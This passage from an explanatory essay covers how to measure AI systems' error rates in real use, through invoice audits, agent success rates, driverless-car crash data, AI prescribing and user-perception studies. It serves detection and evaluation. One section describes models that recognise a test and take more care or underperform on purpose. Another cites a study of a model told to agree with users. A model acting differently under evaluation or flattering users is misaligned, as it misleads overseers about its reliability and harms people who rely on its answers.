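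Having two clerks enter every invoice would cut their error rate to about 1.4%. If this doubled the labour cost, the AI would still be cheaper by just under $2. Clinical data entry isn't invoice processing, so these figures only give reason to doubt the assumption. The company could easily have spent months measuring the software's error rate to a tenth of a percentage point but guessed the clerk's, which matters just as much.

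#### When the averages hide different errors

Running costs aside, requiring 99% accuracy from a machine where people reach 95% makes sense if the machine's average error does five times as much harm as a person's. One machine error in 100 cases then does as much harm as five human errors. Anyone who insists on 99% should therefore be able to show that the machine's errors are that much more harmful.

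In speech recognition, people and machines sometimes make similar mistakes. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017) found that people and a Microsoft system most often got the same short words wrong. The main exception was that the system tended to confuse "uh" with "uh-huh", which people seldom did. In a police interview, that could turn a hesitation into a yes. But IBM's best human transcriber made the same kind of error 11 times on CallHome, so it is not unique to machines.

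Word error rate counts every word the same, so two transcripts with the same rate could differ greatly in how often they reverse what somebody said. IBM's best transcriber left out "not" 13 times on CallHome and inserted it 10 times. Some of these may be harmless differences in writing contractions, but any that reversed the meaning of a sentence counted no more than a missing "oh".

In other work, the difference is likely to be larger. A tired clerk may skip a field but will probably notice an electricity bill for $4 million, which software without a sense of scale might pay. One model may also process every invoice in a company, so a weakness in it can affect all of them, whereas a hundred clerks are less likely to share a bad habit. The company can find out whether these differences matter by sorting the clerks' and the model's errors by severity.

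The comparison also has to include the checks on each worker's output. If a supervisor catches half the clerks' mistakes, the company should compare the AI's error rate with the rate that remains after the supervisor's check. If it plans to check the AI's output too, it should measure what share of the AI's errors that check catches and count only the errors that remain.

Uncertainty about the software's error rate is a better reason to demand a margin. A company may have years of records on its clerks but only a single test of the software. If the software made 9 errors in 300 cases, its observed error rate would be 3%, but its true error rate could be as high as 5.6%. The company could not yet conclude that the software was better than clerks who err 5% of the time. It would be reasonable to ask for stronger evidence before switching, and a longer test of the same software might provide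 it.

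## Records of systems in use

Once the invoice software is in use, the company has more evidence than any test could provide. The software processes a million invoices a year in their real mix, including crumpled scans. By the rule of three, a year without an error would put the error rate below about 3 in a million. But it is hard to know whether there were any errors, because the accounts don't show what the software should have paid each supplier, only what it did pay.

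The recorded error rate also depends on who chose the invoices. If clerks take four out of five of the crumpled scans themselves because they look difficult, the software's record will show an error rate of 1.4%, not the 3% it would have on the full mix. The lower figure is accurate for how the company uses the software now, but it would be badly wrong for deciding whether to let the clerks go.

### Coding agents inside OpenAI

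OpenAI has begun to publish how often AI agents succeed at the programming and experiments its researchers delegate to them every day. In October 2026, agents working without human intervention finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

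The rate varied widely with the kind of work. From August to mid-October, it was 79% for monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. A team that split its requests evenly between the two would see an overall rate of 52%, far from the rate for either task.

No answer key exists for this work, so OpenAI had to infer success from what happened afterwards. Its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), describes how an AI agent classified tasks as successes or failures where it could find evidence of the real outcome. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and excluded those whose outcome was uncertain. The November figures come from an updated version of this method.

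Leaving out uncertain outcomes can matter more than the classifier's errors. Suppose the classifier can judge 600 of 1,000 tasks and finds that 276 of them (46%) succeeded. The true success rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 28%, if the other 400 all failed, to 68%, if they all succeeded. The problem is worse for a good system. If nobody can judge a tenth of a system's cases and it is right on 99% of the rest, its error rate could be anywhere from 0.9% to 10.9%.

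A task that an agent did not finish alone is also not necessarily a failure. *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (Udinmwen, 2026) appears under a summary in which agents "fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks". Some of that 75% may have succeeded after a researcher stepped in. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one intervention. If that was still true in October, when 35% succeeded without help, more than 70% succeeded in total and fewer than 30% failed. An intervention may not indicate a mistake either, since researchers sometimes change their minds about what they want.

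#### Better agents or better choices

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks changed between March and October, so researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate. This alone could double a success rate. Suppose an agent completes 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If 74% of the tasks it gets are hard, it succeeds 23% of the time. If researchers learn to send it fewer hard tasks, so that only 28% are hard, it succeeds 46% of the time with no change in the agent.

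The bias can also go the other way. According to the September report, researchers were giving agents longer and more ambitious work, which would lower the success rate of an agent that had not changed. Sorting tasks by length removes only part of the problem, because a three-hour task can be routine or baffling. OpenAI could separate changes in the agents from changes in the tasks by saving a random sample of the March tasks and running the October agents on them.

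Anthropic publishes a different measure, which shows how much work the company hands over to its Claude models. According to The Rundown AI, these models "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The measure weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on ratings by Claude. The share could rise while the error rate stayed the same or got worse, so it isn't a success rate, though readers could easily mistake it for one.

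### Whether benchmarks overstate what agents can do at work

Naam used these records to argue that forecasts based on benchmarks are badly wrong. For the most capable models on September 1, he derives a benchmark-based 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours. His central estimate for work inside OpenAI is about 12 minutes, and his estimate for Google is about 9 minutes, so the benchmark-based figure is 133 times the first and 177 times the second. The ratios are 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google when he compares each company's figure with the benchmark-based estimate for the same models.

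The 12-minute figure is plausible. Fitting METR's logistic curve to OpenAI's two published rates, using a task near the middle of each band, gives a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. The same curve puts the 99% horizon at 8 seconds, which is meaningless because two success rates below 50% contain almost no information about when an agent becomes 99% reliable.

Naam attributes the gap to selection. A benchmark needs tasks that a program can mark as passed or failed, so its designers end up with clear-cut tasks and leave out the messier ones that fill a working day. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) is consistent with this explanation. It finds that some parts of AI research are becoming automated, but that people remain involved and the process as a whole has not sped up significantly.

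#### Three objections

One of the three objections Naam lists to his own argument is that he may have used the wrong index. His benchmark figures come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and he converts that score into a time horizon. Kinniment and colleagues directly measured 50% horizons of up to 27 hours. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of that, as in the earlier example, it is 5.4 hours, or 27 times the 12 minutes inside OpenAI. That ratio is much smaller than 133 but still large.

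Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. This could explain part of the ratio of 133, which compares OpenAI's agents with the best models from any company. It can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which each compare a company's models with benchmark estimates for the same models. Anthropic has not published comparable success rates, so it is unknown whether its agents also do much worse at work than on tests.

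The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. A benchmark designer normally checks that a task has a solution, but a researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that does not exist or to make an unworkable idea work. Such requests count against the agent however good it is, and they lower an 80% horizon far more than a 50% one. If 15% of the tasks in both of OpenAI's time bands were impossible, refitting the curve to the remaining tasks would raise the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 34. If 30% were impossible, the horizon would be 78 minutes, and the gap with 5.4 hours would shrink to about fourfold.

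The two kinds of record may also measure human time differently. METR times skilled people who are new to a project. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same problems. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, a task estimated at 12 minutes could be one to four hours on METR's scale.

Together, these differences could account for most of the gap, although nobody has measured their size at OpenAI. Naam is right that a company should not expect agents to handle its own 5-hour tasks just because they handle 5-hour tasks on a benchmark. His ratios are much weaker evidence that the benchmarks have misjudged the agents' abilities by a factor of 33. Whether an agent failed because it was incapable or because the request was hopeless matters little to a buyer, who still doesn't get the work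 done.

### Driverless cars

Crashes are easier to count than coding failures, because a collision leaves damage and usually a report. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers driving without a human at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin through January 2025. It was written entirely by Waymo researchers. The human crash rates come from the same cities and are for similar vehicles and roads, which removes much of the bias from Waymo choosing where its cars drive.

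| Kind of crash | Waymo compared with human drivers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions between vehicles at intersections, with any injury | 96% fewer | 87% to 99% |
| Collisions between vehicles at intersections, with an airbag deployed | 91% fewer | 76% to 98% |
| All crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse | 85% fewer | 39% to 99% |

For ordinary injury crashes at intersections, the record is enough to show that Waymo's cars did much better than human drivers, since even the cautious end of the interval is a large improvement. For serious injuries, it shows that they did better but not by how much. The interval runs from almost no such crashes to nearly two thirds as many as human drivers have. An interval this wide is typical of a very small count. For example, two crashes where human drivers would have had 13 would give a similar interval.

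The 56.7 million miles in the study are too few to compare death rates. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have been involved in about 0.6 deaths over that distance. Even a record with no deaths would only show that the driverless rate was less than about five times the human one. If driverless cars are involved in 80% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, a fleet needs about 580 million miles to have a good chance of showing that it is safer at all. That is about ten times the distance in the study, which a large commercial fleet can cover but a test fleet cannot.

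Minor collisions are frequent enough to measure, but the figures for human drivers are incomplete. Drivers often don't report a scraped bumper to the police, while a driverless car's sensors record it and the company has to report many such incidents. A simple comparison of reported crashes would therefore make human drivers look safer than they are. Data on deaths are the most reliable because deaths almost always reach the official records, but deaths are also the rarest outcome.

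The mileage total also covers several years in which Waymo kept changing its software, so the comparison reflects the cars' average performance over that period, not that of the latest version.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Doctors can judge a prescription soon after an AI writes it, without waiting for something to go wrong. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, in Becker's Hospital Review, a physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, physicians review the decisions afterwards, and from then on they check a weekly sample.

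If the first 100 prescriptions are all correct, the upper confidence bound on the error rate is 3%. If all 500 are correct, it is 0.6%. If the true error rate were 0.5%, the AI would have only an 8% chance of making no errors in 500 prescriptions, so the state should decide in advance whether one error in 500 is acceptable.

The rules also limit how much harm an error can do, because the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. An error rate of 0.6% is easier to accept for these than for pills with dangerous side effects. The 500 cases would be no evidence about the AI's error rate with a longer list of drugs or another disease.

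The bound covers only errors that reviewers can detect from the information they have. A physician who sees only what the patient told the AI will also miss anything the patient left out, such as a pregnancy or an allergy. The review would then measure how often the AI's decision was wrong given its information, but a patient could still have a bad outcome after a decision that looked right. Following up with a random sample of patients a few weeks later would catch some of these cases.

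The weekly samples, by contrast, are for detecting when the system gets worse. Suppose physicians check 20 prescriptions a week and an update raises the error rate to 3%. They have a 46% chance of seeing an error in the first week and an 84% chance within three weeks. If the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a week, about 90 patients will have received a wrong prescription by the end of the third week. A larger sample just after each update would shorten the delay without adding much work over a year.

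### How to audit live work

The invoice company can pay people to check a random sample of finished work, as Utah's reviewers do. At $5 an invoice, 400 checks cost $2,000. A random sample contains few errors, though, and the company usually has some idea where the errors are. An invoice may be suspicious because the software reported low confidence, the amount doesn't match the purchase order, or the supplier is new.

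Suppose the company flags 5% of its invoices this way. The software gets 20% of the flagged invoices wrong and 0.5% of the others, so its overall error rate is:

> 5% × 20% + 95% × 0.5% = 1.475%

If auditors check 400 invoices in the natural proportions, 20 flagged and 380 others, and combine the two groups' error rates as above, the standard error of the estimate is 0.56 percentage points. (A plain random sample, in which the number of flagged invoices is left to chance, gives 0.60.) As with the crumpled scans earlier, checking more of the suspicious ones and reweighting gives a more precise estimate. The best division is in proportion to:

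> share of all invoices × √(error rate × (1 − error rate))

This gives 92 flagged invoices and 308 others, and lowers the standard error to 0.44 points. A plain random sample would need about 770 invoices for the same precision.

If the auditors found 18 errors among the 92 flagged invoices and 2 among the 308 others, the estimated error rate would be 5% × 18/92 + 95% × 2/308, or about 1.6%, rather than the 5% obtained by dividing 20 errors by 400 invoices.

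Errors are easy to find among the flagged invoices, but an audit of only those invoices would miss about a third of all the errors in this example, which are in unflagged invoices. Every invoice needs some known chance of being sampled, even if that chance is small for most of them.

There is a 21% chance that the 308 unflagged invoices will contain no errors. The calculated standard error for the unflagged group would then be zero, even though, by the rule of three, its error rate could still be almost 1%, enough to double the total. A company that needs a firm upper bound should therefore check more unflagged invoices than the formula recommends. The formula also requires error rates that aren't known at the start, so the company has to estimate them roughly with a small first audit.

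If the company cares more about the money lost to errors than the number of errors, it should also check large payments more often. A mistake on a $200,000 invoice can cost more than a year of misspelt street names, and an audit that samples all invoices at the same rate will seldom include an invoice that large.

### Errors that nobody reports

Many companies rely on complaints instead of audits. Complaints cost nothing to collect and cover every case, but they depend on somebody noticing an error and having a reason to report it. Suppose the software gets 10,000 of a million invoices wrong in a year, half of them underpayments and half overpayments. If suppliers report 90% of the underpayments and 10% of the overpayments, the company will hear about 5,000 errors, of which 4,500 are underpayments. It will put the error rate at 0.5% instead of 1%, wrongly conclude that the software tends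 to pay too little, and not learn of 4,500 overpayments that suppliers have kept.

A random audit can show what share of errors the complaints miss. If auditors find 100 errors and suppliers had complained about 25 of them, about a quarter of errors lead to a complaint, so 2,000 confirmed complaints would imply about 8,000 errors. The estimate is rough, because 25 out of 100 is compatible with a reporting rate from 17% to 35%, and so with a total of 5,800 to 11,800 errors. The audit could estimate the total without the complaints, but comparing the two also lets the company use later complaints as a cheap warning signal, as long as suppliers' habits don't change.

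Some errors are found only when other people have a reason to look closely. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model. The Rundown AI reports that the next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, after a sign error undermined one argument and work that depended on it, and revised 14 others. The results were prominent, and many mathematicians wanted to read them. A similar error in an ordinary company's spreadsheet might never reach anyone able to recognise it, and the spreadsheet would be recorded as a success.

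The withdrawals also show that one mistake can appear in the records as several errors. Similarly, if an invoice program saves the wrong bank account number for a supplier, it will send every later payment to the wrong account. The company then has one mistake to correct but possibly hundreds of payments to recover, and its records should show both numbers.

### When a model can recognise a test

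Records of real work have another advantage if a system behaves differently under test. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect a laboratory emissions test and pollute less while it lasted. A language model may recognise a test without being programmed to, because test cases often have invented company names, unusually tidy files or obvious traps. Google includes both evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of Gemini 4 Argon's chemical and biological risks. For ordinary office work, the greater worry is that a model takes more care in a test than on the job.

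An audit avoids the problem if the company picks the invoices only after the software has processed them, because the software then cannot distinguish the ones that will be checked. Adding invoices with known answers to the daily work also gives the company an answer key, but this is less reliable because the added invoices may look different from real ones.

The company can also measure the difference by running the same invoices twice, once in normal use and once in its test set-up. It needs to check only the invoices on which the two results differ, because the others are either right both times or wrong in the same way. Suppose the results differ on 60 of 2,000 invoices, and the live result is wrong on 45 of them and the test result on 15. Random variation between runs should produce about equal numbers, so a split this uneven is very unlikely to be chance. The test set-up would make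 the software look 1.5 percentage points more accurate than it is in normal use.

A gap like this doesn't prove that the model recognised the test. The live system might use an older version of the software or cut off long documents to save money. The company can look for such causes by making the test more like real use, one change at a time, until the gap disappears. Until it finds the cause, it should base its decisions on the live error rate.

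## What users' impressions can and cannot detect

A clerk who checks 50 of the software's invoices has a 61% chance of finding no errors if the true error rate is 1%, and a 36% chance if it is 2% (0.99^50 and 0.98^50). A clerk who finds none will probably conclude that the software is reliable. But if the two rates seemed equally likely beforehand, the clean run raises the probability that the rate is 1% to only 62%. At $500 per error, the company saves $2.4 million a year if the rate is 1% and loses $2.6 million if it is 2%.

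Comparing two versions from memory works no better. Suppose an update halves the error rate from 2% to 1%, and a clerk checks 50 invoices before the update and 50 after. The clerk would see fewer errors after the update 47% of the time and the same number 35% of the time. The other 18% of the time, the clerk would see more errors and think the update had made the software worse.

The company could learn much more by adding up its clerks' error counts. If 40 clerks each check 50 invoices and write down every error, they should find about 20 errors at a 1% error rate and 40 at a 2% rate. A cut-off of 30 errors would identify the right rate more than 95% of the time. Adding up the counts reduces chance variation, but it does not help if most of the clerks are biased in the same direction.

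### What pushes impressions up or down

Users tend to give an AI system the tasks they expect it to do well, which makes it look better than it would on the full mix of tasks. The clerks who kept most of the crumpled scans for themselves, for instance, saw an error rate of 1.4% instead of 3%. In a study of software developers by METR (2026), some said they attempted different kinds of task with AI agents, to suit the agents' strengths.

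Users also miss errors, sometimes through inattention and sometimes because they cannot recognise them. Most people interviewed for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) said they could generally tell when ChatGPT was wrong, especially on subjects they knew. One judged by whether the wording seemed odd, which does not help to catch a fluent mistake. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, points out that omissions are even harder to detect because the reader has to recognise that something is absent. If the clerks recognise only half the errors on the invoices they hand over, the apparent error rate falls from 1.4% to 0.7%, less than a quarter of the true rate on the full mix.

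Users' confidence that they have checked properly is not much of a safeguard. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.05) between researchers' confidence in their checking and the number of ways they checked. Their confidence in the tool was a better predictor (0.33).

An agreeable manner can also raise a system's ratings. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model different instructions and tested its accuracy when a simulated user repeatedly challenged its answers. It was right 81.9% of the time when told to put accuracy first, 59.6% with no special instructions, and 8.7% when told to agree with the user. About 400 people then used one of these versions, or a milder agreeable one, to discuss policy or get feedback on emails. They rated the most accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than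 the others, and as less trustworthy than the one with no special instructions. Their ratings were not entirely irrational, because the policy questions had no right answer and the finished emails were about equally good, but they show that satisfaction scores can move in the opposite direction to accuracy.

Striking failures probably lower users' impressions of an AI system. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, cardiologists describe an AI scribe, a program that drafts a medical note from a doctor's conversation with a patient, that turned the drug pantoprazole into the Dutch word for plant care. A doctor will remember that mistake for years, though it is easy to spot and correct. A dose that is wrong but plausible is more dangerous, yet the doctor is much more likely to forget it.

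The experimental evidence for this bias is mixed. Earlier research found that people abandoned simple algorithms after small mistakes and penalised them more harshly than they penalised human advisers. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people a diagram-drawing tool that failed on one, three or five of ten tasks. Participants then bid for the chance to use it, with a 50-cent reward for each success. Their bids averaged 27, 24 and 21 cents respectively. Failures on easy tasks, which ought to be more surprising, lowered bids by only a cent or two more than failures on hard ones, and that difference could be due to chance. If anything, these users reacted too little, because the drop in the tool's success rate from 90% to 50% lowered its expected value by up to 20 cents but lowered bids by only six.

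A system's reputation can raise or lower users' impressions of it. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 people use one of six models after reading a description that was accurate, too flattering or not flattering enough. Some people using GPT-5, for example, thought they had GPT-3.5. Before starting, people who had read a flattering description rated the model's intelligence at 5.5 out of 7, and those who had read an unflattering one rated it at 4.8. After three tasks the gap was smaller but still there, even though the description did not affect the quality of the work. How well the tasks went did not predict how much people changed their minds.

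Users who judge an AI system by last year's version may overestimate its current error rate. If error rates on short tasks fall tenfold in about a year, as METR's trend would imply, a system that users remember as having a 5% error rate may now have a rate of 0.5%.

### METR's trial of felt and measured speed

METR has directly tested how well skilled people judge AI's effect on their work, although it measured speed rather than errors. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards.

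The developers listed real tasks that needed doing, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Each of the 246 tasks was then randomly assigned, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported how long each task took, including changes made after a colleague's review, and usually recorded their screens. The analysis adjusted for how difficult they had expected each task to be.

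| Effect of AI on completion time | Change |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 24% shorter |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% shorter |
| Economists' forecast | 39% shorter |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% shorter |
| Measured | 19% longer (95% interval: 2% to 39% longer) |

A task that would have taken an hour without AI therefore took about 71 minutes with it, but the developers believed it had taken about 48. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would be long. But they did each task only once, with or without AI, so they had to estimate AI's effect without seeing both times for any task.

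The trial provides little evidence about reliability, because AI could have slowed the developers down while producing perfect code, or saved them time while leaving bugs. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, but they may have rejected some that would have worked. The result is a reason to distrust self-reports, but it applies only partly to self-reports about errors, because users can find errors by checking for them but cannot observe how long a task would have taken otherwise. Becker and colleagues also warn against generalising to less familiar projects or to later AI tools.

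METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both results are consistent with AI having no effect on how long the tasks took.

By then, METR was struggling to find developers willing to do half their work without AI. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them by hand, and one finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Some ran several agents at once and could not say how long any one task had taken. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates, but calls the data very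 weak evidence of how large it is. The tasks missing from the study are the ones developers expected AI to help with most. Leaving them out lowers the measured benefit, while in ordinary work the same tasks probably raise developers' opinion of AI a lot.

Surveys avoid the recruitment problem, but they rely on self-reports, which the first trial called into question. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's staff, who knew about the first trial, reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group.

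People misjudge the time saved on trivial tasks too. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), one group predicted that AI would save 55.7 seconds on simple jobs such as arithmetic and short summaries. When another group did the jobs, AI saved 7.5 seconds. In a further experiment, using AI made the illusion worse, as people who had just used it were more inclined than those who had worked alone to think it was faster.

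### Perceived and measured accuracy

Studies that compare perceived with actual accuracy are more directly relevant to error rates. Research led by the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers found that people generally overestimate the accuracy of language models' answers (UC Irvine, 2025). People were also worse than the models at telling right answers from wrong ones. Both gaps narrowed when explanations were worded to reflect the model's confidence, according to *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024).

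*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested 86 Python programmers. Each judged ten assertions written by AI, half of them wrong. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result. A wrong one might, for example, check whether any two numbers in a list are close together but ignore pairs of identical numbers. The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. A poor explanation from the AI made them more confident than no explanation.

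These programmers could not measure a small error rate, because they caught 49% of the errors and wrongly rejected 26% of the correct assertions. They would report an error rate of about 27% for a system whose true rate was 3%, and 26% for one whose true rate was 1%, according to the formula for imperfect graders. In ordinary use, where most of the output is right, people would probably raise fewer false alarms and miss more errors.

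Users' impressions contain some information about accuracy. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants rated genuine answers as more accurate than made-up ones under all five conditions tested. Professionals can also roughly estimate a high error rate. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British family doctors, 44% of those using AI scribes said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. When American physicians rated AI-written notes one at a time in a hospital pilot, they found at least one fault in 32%. The comparison is loose because the software and the definitions differed. But a doctor who finds a fault in one note in 5 soon has enough cases to judge the rate, whereas collecting enough cases would take much longer if the fault appeared in one note in 500.

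### What specialists notice

Impressions are much better at showing that a kind of failure exists than at showing how common it is. One confirmed case proves that it happens, while 300 clean tests cannot rule out a rate just under 1%. Specialists also notice failures that benchmark designers never thought of. The cardiologists with the plant-care note once found the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a draft, after a patient had described earlier cancer treatment. A general test of medical knowledge would not cover cancer advice in a heart specialist's note.

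Specialists reveal more when asked specific questions than when asked general ones. In *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes*, 11 of 19 comments on the notes' general quality were positive, but 28 of 33 comments on accuracy were negative. A hospital that asked its doctors only whether they liked the tool could easily have missed the problem with accuracy.

Users can also tell testers where to look for errors. In the British survey, 38% of the doctors using AI scribes said errors were more common when several patients or carers were in the room, and 35% said the same about patients with complex histories. Testers can include extra consultations of both kinds and reweight the results, as with the crumpled scans.

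### From a complaint to a measurement

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, used an AI scribe to draft 7,545 notes in the summer of 2024. To measure the scribe's errors, the hospital defined four kinds: wrongly included or misattributed remarks, omissions, inventions, and bias against vulnerable patients. The physicians rated 356 notes and scored each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. An instruction to start aspirin that was never part of the plan scored 4. Filling in the rating form took a median of 38 seconds.

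Omissions were the most common error, appearing in 18% of the notes. Nineteen notes, or 5.3%, contained an error rated 4 or 5. The exact 95% interval is about 3% to 8%, and the real uncertainty is larger because some physicians may have been stricter than others. The physicians were also volunteers who knew that AI had written the notes, and they rated notes from their own visits.

The pilot had no human-written notes for comparison, and such a comparison can change how a complaint should be interpreted. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports six omissions in 50 AI drafts. The researchers also checked 36 notes that six physicians had written by hand for the same cases, and 21 of them left out the same item.

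Suppose a clerk complains that the invoice software drops the minus sign on credit notes, so that the company pays suppliers money they owe the company. The company could define the error as a recorded total whose sign differs from the one on the document. It could then draw at random 300 credit notes that the software processed, leaving out the five that prompted the complaint, and mix in 300 that clerks processed. The grader would see each document and the recorded total, but not who or what processed it.

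If the grader finds six errors among the software's 300 items, the estimated error rate is 2%, with an interval from 0.7% to 4.3%. Adding the five known errors would have raised the estimate to 3.6%, only because somebody had already noticed them. If the clerks made one error in their 300 items, they would look better than the software, but two equally accurate processors would split seven errors at least that unevenly about one time in eight.

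If the software handles 20,000 credit notes a year, it drops the sign on about 400 of them, or between 150 and 860. Paying a $500 credit instead of deducting it costs the company $1,000 if it never recovers the money, so even 150 such errors would cost about $150,000 a year. A fixed rule that blocks payments on anything marked as a credit note would prevent most of that loss and cost much less.

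## Human checking, deferral and the error that remains

When people check the software's output before the company acts on it, the losses depend on the final error rate, the share of tasks still wrong after the check. If reviewers look at every case:

> final error rate = residual error rate × (1 − share of errors the reviewers catch)

If the residual error rate is 3% and reviewers catch 60% of the errors, the error rate falls to 1.2%. In the invoice example, this cuts the expected loss from $15 per invoice to $6. Adding ten cents for the software brings the total to $6.10, compared with $7.50 for a clerk working alone. Using the software with reviewers therefore saves money only if each review costs less than $1.40. Reviewers can also introduce errors. If they wrongly change 0.5% of the correct invoices, the final error rate is about 1.7%, and the clerk would be cheaper even if the reviews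 were free.

To remove an error, someone has to notice it and then correct it properly. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in American food benefits, assumes that an AI flags 80% of the detectable errors and that people correct 80% of the real errors it flags, which removes 64% of the detectable errors. If either rate drops to 60%, only 48% are removed. When the simulated AI flagged 60%, 17 jurisdictions met the target error rate by reviewing only the flagged cases, and 25 met it by combining this with ordinary reviews. The rates are assumed, but the results show the value of also checking some cases that the AI hasn't flagged.

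### Handing over the doubtful cases

Deferral means handing a case to a person because the software may be wrong. It costs less than reviewing everything, but it works only if the errors are concentrated in the cases the company hands over. Suppose the software gets 300 of 10,000 invoices wrong, and the 1,000 invoices on which it is least confident contain 210 of those errors, or 70%. The other 9,000 contain 90 errors, an error rate of 1.0%. For the whole system:

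> final error rate = residual error rate × (1 − share of errors handed over) + share of cases handed over × people's error rate on them

If clerks get 0.5% of the deferred invoices wrong, the final error rate is 0.95% and the total cost is $5.35 per invoice. But invoices that confuse the software may also confuse people. If all the clerks' usual mistakes fall in the deferred tenth, clerks get 5% of those invoices wrong. The final error rate is then 1.4% and the cost is $7.60 per invoice, ten cents more than if clerks processed everything.

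Deferral depends on discrimination, which is how well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Software can be well calibrated without discriminating at all, by giving every invoice a confidence equal to its overall accuracy. Halving well-calibrated scores would ruin their calibration but keep their ranking, so the company could still hand over the same invoices. Calibration matters when the company sets a cut-off, such as 95% confidence, without labelled cases to test it on.

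To see the trade-off, a tester ranks labelled cases by confidence, removes the least confident ones step by step, and plots the error rate among the remaining cases against the share kept. For the 10,000 invoices, the curve might look like this:

| Share of cases kept | Errors among them | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 300 | 3.0% |
| 90% | 90 | 1.0% |
| 80% | 60 | 0.75% |
| 50% | 30 | 0.6% |

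A confidence score unrelated to correctness would give a flat line at 3%, while a perfect one would reach zero with 97% of the cases kept. Here, handing over the first tenth of cases removes 210 errors, and handing over the next four tenths removes only 60. The software makes the last 30 errors with high confidence, so removing them through deferral would take a lot of human checking. This end of the curve is also the hardest to measure. With 1,000 test invoices instead of 10,000, the last row would be based on three errors.

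If the confidence scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, catching 70% of the errors by handing over 10% of the cases requires a discrimination score of about 0.91, where 0.5 is chance. GPT-5.5 scored 0.72 on the airline tasks used by Rabanser and colleagues, and some agents scored barely above 0.5. At 0.72, handing over 10% of the cases would catch about 31% of the errors and leave an error rate of 2.3% among the remaining cases.

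Accuracy is a poor guide to how much work deferral will create. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test, READY, in which two systems differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy. To bring both up to 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the cases for one system and 29.6% for the other, a difference of 96,000 reviews per million cases. The systems in this test and in the airline tasks fail often, so the results are weak evidence of how well a model that errs on 3% of its tasks can identify those errors.

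### What conformal risk control guarantees

Conformal risk control is a statistical method for choosing the confidence cut-off. The company takes a sample of *n* labelled cases and finds the lowest cut-off that satisfies:

> (errors in the cases kept + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target error rate

With 1,000 invoices and a target of 1%, the cut-off can let through at most nine errors. The method then guarantees that the next invoice has at most a 1% chance of being both kept and wrong. This holds however bad the confidence scores are, because poor scores only make the company hand over more cases. The general version works for any loss that has an upper limit and never rises as the cut-off gets stricter, so a company could also use it to limit the average dollar loss, counting each loss only up to some cap.

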